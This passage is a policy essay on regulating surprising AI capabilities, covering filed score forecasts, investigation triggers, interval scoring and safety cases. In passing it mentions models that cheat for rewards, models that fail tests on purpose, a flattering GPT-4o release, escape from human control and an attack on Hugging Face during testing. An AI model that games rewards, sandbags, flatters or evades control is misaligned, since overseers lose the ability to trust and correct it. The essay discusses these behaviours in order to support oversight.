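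Competition makes the temptation stronger. In February 2026, Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping its firmest commitments to hold back models. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

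The new policy also warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The pause would help if rivals joined it, or if the careful developer's model was the more dangerous one. Otherwise, customers would switch to a developer that takes more risks, and the careful developer would have less influence and less money for safety research.

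thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises on which people had based important decisions. The new version asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and a company can always convince itself if it wants to release something badly enough. "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here", thezvi wrote. The post also quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks that voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic, while in the lead, doesn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone.

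Anthropic's argument about rivals has some force, but every company can make it about every other company, and if they all do, nobody waits. Anthropic also earns money by not waiting. One company's restraint can sometimes influence others. The earlier policy had some success at first, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A law that bound all developers in a country would remove much of the problem at home, though foreign companies might still gain. But thezvi concedes that letting a government judge whether an explanation is good enough would give it an arbitrary veto over every release, which it could use to pressure a company for unrelated reasons.

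### Looking without having to find

Requiring developers to explain every model before release is unworkable because leading models lack such explanations, but developers could still be required to investigate surprises. A developer could meet that requirement by investigating properly, even if it didn't find the mechanism. United States drug rules treat most unexplained discrepancies this way.

The difference between surprise and danger is also a strong objection to the gate. For a trigger, it is mainly a reason to ask first whether the new skill could hurt anyone, and to stop there if it couldn't. Known dangers would still need their own tests, whether or not anyone had forecast them.

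Competition is a serious objection to a company waiting alone for months for an explanation that may never come, but a weak objection to a three-day investigation. If investigations had no time limit, a trigger for investigation could become a condition of release, and the objection would then apply in full.

London's argument and the Riemann proof also don't rule out treating developers' sense of magic as a trigger for investigation, since the investigation can end with an explanation, a good trial or a complete check of the output. For narrow uses, a trial or check may be enough.

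Concealment is a bigger risk with a trigger than with a gate, because a trigger depends on somebody noticing a surprise and reporting it, and a developer can avoid both. But developers would have much less reason to hide a surprise under a trigger, because admitting to one would usually mean a few days' work, whereas under a gate it could stop the release.

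## How could a rule about surprises be written and enforced?

A rule about surprises could require a developer to write down what it expects from a new model, test the model, and investigate any result that differs greatly from the forecast within a fixed time. Researchers have worked out in some detail how to make the forecasts and what kind of safety argument a developer could make at the end. They have written much less about the steps in between, such as deciding who may close an investigation that found no cause, so anyone writing a complete procedure would have to invent part of it.

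### What should a developer predict?

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou and colleagues propose a research field called "Predictable AI". They write that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether someone can explain it afterwards. They want forecasts of whether a model's output will be correct, safe or otherwise good enough. They don't expect anyone to predict the exact output, since people often use AI to get something they couldn't have produced themselves. A regulator could ask for the same forecasts.

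Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the average error of the best forecaster that a given budget allows. A model can therefore surprise its developer and still be quite predictable, because the developer may not have tried very hard to predict its behavior. They leave open how predictable a system must be before people rely on it, so a regulator would have to decide that. The regulator could not aim for predictability alone, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

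### Filing the forecast

OpenAI set a precedent when it registered a forecast of GPT-4's programming score before training finished. It wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that such forecasts can improve decisions about safety and deployment, but *Beyond Scaling* (2025) points out that the company did not explain its method in detail. A rule could require developers to file their method with the forecast, so that a reviewer can judge whether an accurate forecast was just luck.

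Companies that follow the EU's code of practice already have to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk, and a sample safety framework from METR (2025) has a section for these estimates. CADE's news item *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a European Commission taskforce has considered combining companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. Reviewers could then see when one company expected much slower progress than the others. A rule about surprises would also need expected scores on particular tests, because a date alone is too vague.

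A forecast needs to specify the test conditions as well as the score. Costa (2026) explains in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a result also depends on the version of the test, the model's instructions and tools, the computing power it may use, and who or what marks its answers. If any of these changes after the developer files its forecast, an ordinary model can produce a surprising result.

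METR, for example, measures the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time. Costa compared the results of seven models on the old and new versions of this measure. A model that handled tasks twice as long as another model did on the old version typically handled tasks about 2.3 times as long on the new one. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6.

The filing should also define success by a fixed score. Howe forecast when small models would learn a skill, and at first counted it as learned once a model reached half of its own highest score. One unusual result late in training was enough to distort that definition, so Howe replaced it with a fixed threshold.

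Developers could file a first forecast before the main training run and update it whenever they test a saved copy of the model. The rule should require companies to keep every version of the forecast, and someone outside the company should hold a copy. Howe recorded each prediction publicly before collecting the data and published the ones that failed, but no third party held the record. If a company worries about competitors, a regulator could keep its forecasts sealed until release.

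Developers may also be able to forecast some propensities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that uses measurements from training to predict whether a model will later cheat to earn its rewards. When comparing a model that later cheats with one that doesn't, the method ranks the cheating model as the greater risk 82% of the time. Developers could use it to decide which models to watch, but it is too unreliable to show that a particular model won't cheat.

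### A forecast of 62 and a result of 78

Suppose a company forecasts that its next model will find 62% of the security flaws in a fixed test, with a 90% interval of 55% to 69%, and the model then finds 78%. The company had estimated a 5% chance of a score below 55% and a 5% chance of one above 69%.

On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The company's standard deviation is therefore

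(69 − 62) / 1.645 ≈ 4.26

and the result is

(78 − 62) / 4.26 ≈ 3.8

standard deviations too high. If the company's forecast was right, it would see a score this high about once in 12,000 tries. Real forecasting errors don't follow a normal curve so neatly, and very large ones are more common than it implies, so the 3.8 is best read as a measure of how big the miss was.

A single miss means much less. Suppose the company files 40 forecasts for each model and its 90% intervals are well calibrated, meaning they contain the result 90% of the time. It will still miss about four times per model by chance. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 98.5%, so a rule triggered by any miss would flag almost every model.

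The company could record every miss but investigate only those larger than three standard deviations. With 40 calibrated forecasts, chance alone would then trigger an investigation of about one model in ten. The company could also investigate any model with eight or more misses of any size, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic because scores on different tests tend to rise together. A model that is better than expected overall might beat 20 forecasts at once, and the company should treat that as one large surprise. It should also look into scores that are far below forecast, since the test may be broken or the model may be failing on purpose.

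All this works only if the company tests often enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer no credit for its promise to run evaluations on "an ongoing basis". The paper recommends a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power, partly to allow for unexpected behaviour.

### Sorting and investigating

Staff would next sort the surprises by risk area, such as hacking, weapons, escaping human control and automated AI research. If the model had unexpectedly learned to add, they could check that the skill was harmless, record it and move on. The score of 78 concerns hacking, so it would need a proper investigation. Staff should treat a surprise they can't place in any area as potentially dangerous until they have tested it further.

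Investigators would start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They would repeat the test exactly as the company had filed it, in case someone had given the model better tools or more time. Then they would write new questions of the same difficulty. If the score fell to 63, the model had probably seen the old questions in training. That would partly explain the high score and give no cause for alarm about hacking. If the score stayed near 78, the skill would be real. The team would then test saved copies of the model to find out when the skill appeared, and check related skills, such as turning a flaw into a working attack.

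Finally, the company could file new forecasts for tests it had not yet run. If those were accurate, it would have some reason to trust its forecasts again, even if it still didn't know how the model finds flaws.

### Closing a case without a cause

At NASA, a project manager can accept the risk of a problem whose cause is unknown, but a manager at an AI company may have a conflict of interest because their own launch is late. The company could instead let ordinary staff close harmless cases and a senior safety officer close dangerous ones once their cause is known. Someone outside the company would decide the dangerous cases that nobody could explain.

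Parts of this arrangement already exist in writing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the EU code agree to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. They also agree to decide, based on those risks, whether to go ahead with a model's development, sale or use. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to be "credible, candid and disinterested", and thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

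When a surprise has no known cause, the outsider could ask for a safety case, which Balesni and colleagues define as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to do significant harm in a particular setting. The developer first specifies the outcomes it must prevent, then argues that deployment won't lead to them. The argument doesn't have to produce a probability, and Balesni and colleagues think any probability calculated today would very likely be wrong.

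If the company never finds out why its model scored 78, it could list the explanations it hasn't ruled out and plan for the worst of them, which might be that the model is even better at hacking than the test can measure. If the company's monitoring and blocks would still prevent serious attacks by customers, the reviewer could let it sell access to the model but forbid it to publish the parameters, since anyone who downloaded them could remove the blocks.

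The reviewer could also limit the model to conditions in which people can predict that it will work, which Zhou and colleagues call its "validity envelope". They describe an experiment in which a small separate program predicted whether GPT-3 would succeed at tidying up data. Rejecting tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This approach is better at preventing mistakes than misuse, because attackers will look for ways to use the model outside those conditions.

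The investigation would also need a deadline. For example, the company might get two working days to sort a surprise and ten more to investigate it. What happens on the last day matters more than the number of days. If the company could then release the model automatically, it might wait out the deadline instead of investigating. But if it had to find a cause before release, every unexplained surprise would block the model, when the rule was only meant to trigger an investigation. A better default would be to send the unfinished file to the outside reviewer, who would have three days to approve the release, restrict it, hold it because of a specific danger, or allow one extension for a specific test.

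### When a tester only has a feeling

A tester who feels that an update is slightly off has no forecast to compare it with, so these reports need a separate procedure. The tester might file a one-sentence report, and the company would then have to give them two days and a colleague to help collect examples. If they found a pattern, as OpenAI's testers might have with the flattering version of GPT-4o, the company could turn it into a test. If they found nothing, the report would stay on file and the release could go ahead.

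Most of these reports will probably be false alarms, so testers would soon stop reporting if their company held false alarms against them. Balesni and colleagues think a comprehensive safety case would probably need whistleblower protections. The EU code asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is sensible but hard to enforce.

A rule could forbid companies to punish anyone for an honest report, and require a copy to go straight to the outside reviewer so that a manager couldn't withhold it. It could also require every tester to record a judgement before release, even if it is only "nothing seems wrong". A worried tester would then not have to volunteer an objection while everyone else stayed silent.

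### The temptation to predict everything

A developer could avoid almost all surprises by forecasting a score between 20 and 100. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a way to discourage this, which they recommended for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital admissions. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval:

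*score* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × *d*

The interval runs from *l* to *u*, and *d* is how far the result falls outside it, or zero if it falls inside. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so each point outside adds 20 to the score. A lower score is better.

If the model gets 64, the interval of 55 to 69 scores 14 and the interval of 20 to 100 scores 80. Both contain the result, but the narrow one is much more informative. If the model gets 78, though, the narrow interval scores 14 + 20 × 9 = 194 while the wide one still scores 80, so a single result can make an evasive forecast look better than an honest one.

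Honest forecasts do best on average. If the company raises the top of its interval by one point, it always adds one point to its penalty for width, but it removes about 20 points of penalty if the result is above the interval. The change is therefore worth making only if the company thinks the chance of such a result is greater than 5%. It should set the top where it sees exactly a 5% chance of a higher result and, by the same reasoning, the bottom where it sees a 5% chance of a lower one, which gives its honest 90% interval.

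The table gives the average scores the company should expect if it really believes its forecast of 62, with a standard deviation of 4.26.

| Interval it files | Average score |
|---|---|
| 60 to 64 | 39 |
| 55 to 69 (honest) | 18 |
| 50 to 74 | 24 |
| 20 to 100 | 80 |

This works only if the company cares only about its score. *Eliciting beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) used theory and experiments to show that such scores can distort what people report when they have a financial stake in the outcome. Suppose a miss delays a release, and the company considers that as bad as 500 points on the interval score. Its honest interval has a 10% chance of missing, so the total expected penalty is about 18 + 50 = 68. The interval of 50 to 74 has only a 0.5% chance of missing, for a total of about 27, so the company would be better off hedging.

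The simplest remedy is to have a missed forecast trigger only a short investigation, which can run alongside other release work. A rule could also discourage wide intervals by requiring companies to prepare for the top of their forecast. For example, a company that forecasts a hacking score of 20 to 100 could have to prepare safeguards for a model that scores 100. That would give it a reason to narrow the interval, but also a reason to set the top too low, so reviewers would have to watch for that.

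Outsiders could make their own forecasts for comparison, but they would need the company's data. Costa found no public estimate of the computing power used to train 19 of 27 closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private). Outsiders should also run some of the tests, using questions the company hasn't seen, because a developer can test a model badly to bring a high score back within the forecast interval.

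If regulators looked at forecasts only after something had gone wrong, they could end up rewarding companies that always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 results and compared the best possible forecaster with one who always predicted far too high. The second forecaster's average squared error was about ten times as large over all the results (6.96 against 0.67), but it was smaller among the highest 5% of results (1.61 against 2.12).

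*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. A regulator could take every case in which a company gave a 10% chance of some dangerous skill and check whether the skill appeared in about 10% of them. This requires many forecasts, so the regulator would need to collect them across several models to judge a company fairly.

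Penalties should apply to missing, late or altered filings and to skipped tests, but not to wrong forecasts. In Europe, companies that sign the EU code must already give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk before putting it on the market, and keep the report up to date. The filings could go into that report.

### Recording, triggering or gating

The three strengths of rule differ most in what happens after a false alarm.

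| | Record the surprise | Trigger an investigation | Gate the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hours per model once the tests exist | Days per large surprise | Possibly months, with no limit if nobody finds a cause |
| Result of a false alarm | An extra entry in a file | A few wasted days | A sound model held back |
| Easiest way to evade it | File wide intervals | File wide intervals or test badly | The same, or invent an explanation |
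| Use inside the company | Easy to require, hard to check | Staff investigate while access is limited | Staff need to run the model to explain it |

For public deployment, recording takes little enough work to apply to every forecast. It won't stop a dangerous release, but both of the stronger rules depend on it. A trigger adds a modest amount of work if it excludes small misses. A gate that required an explanation for every miss would hold back nearly every model, even if the company's forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Limiting the gate to misses of more than three standard deviations would reduce false alarms to about one model in ten, but each one could still delay a release indefinitely.

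Internal deployment is harder to regulate because it has no launch date and no customers to notice a problem. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model can cause unacceptable harm before its public release, so a safety case should cover its use within the company too. The rule would have to define when internal deployment begins. A reasonable point is when the model first gets tools or a network connection that could affect anything outside an isolated test. A rule that applied only once staff started using the model for ordinary work would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

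A strict gate makes little sense at that stage, because investigators have to run the model to find out why it surprised them. A trigger could instead require the company to keep the model isolated and closely monitored until the investigation ends, while other staff keep using the previous model. False alarms would usually be less disruptive than a delayed public release, although they could still slow the company's research.

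A developer could evade the rule more easily when using a model internally, since outsiders can't see when staff start using it. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work once its models reach the company's threshold for automated research. If a regulator required similar logs from every large developer, an auditor could compare the date a model first got network access with the date its last open case was closed.
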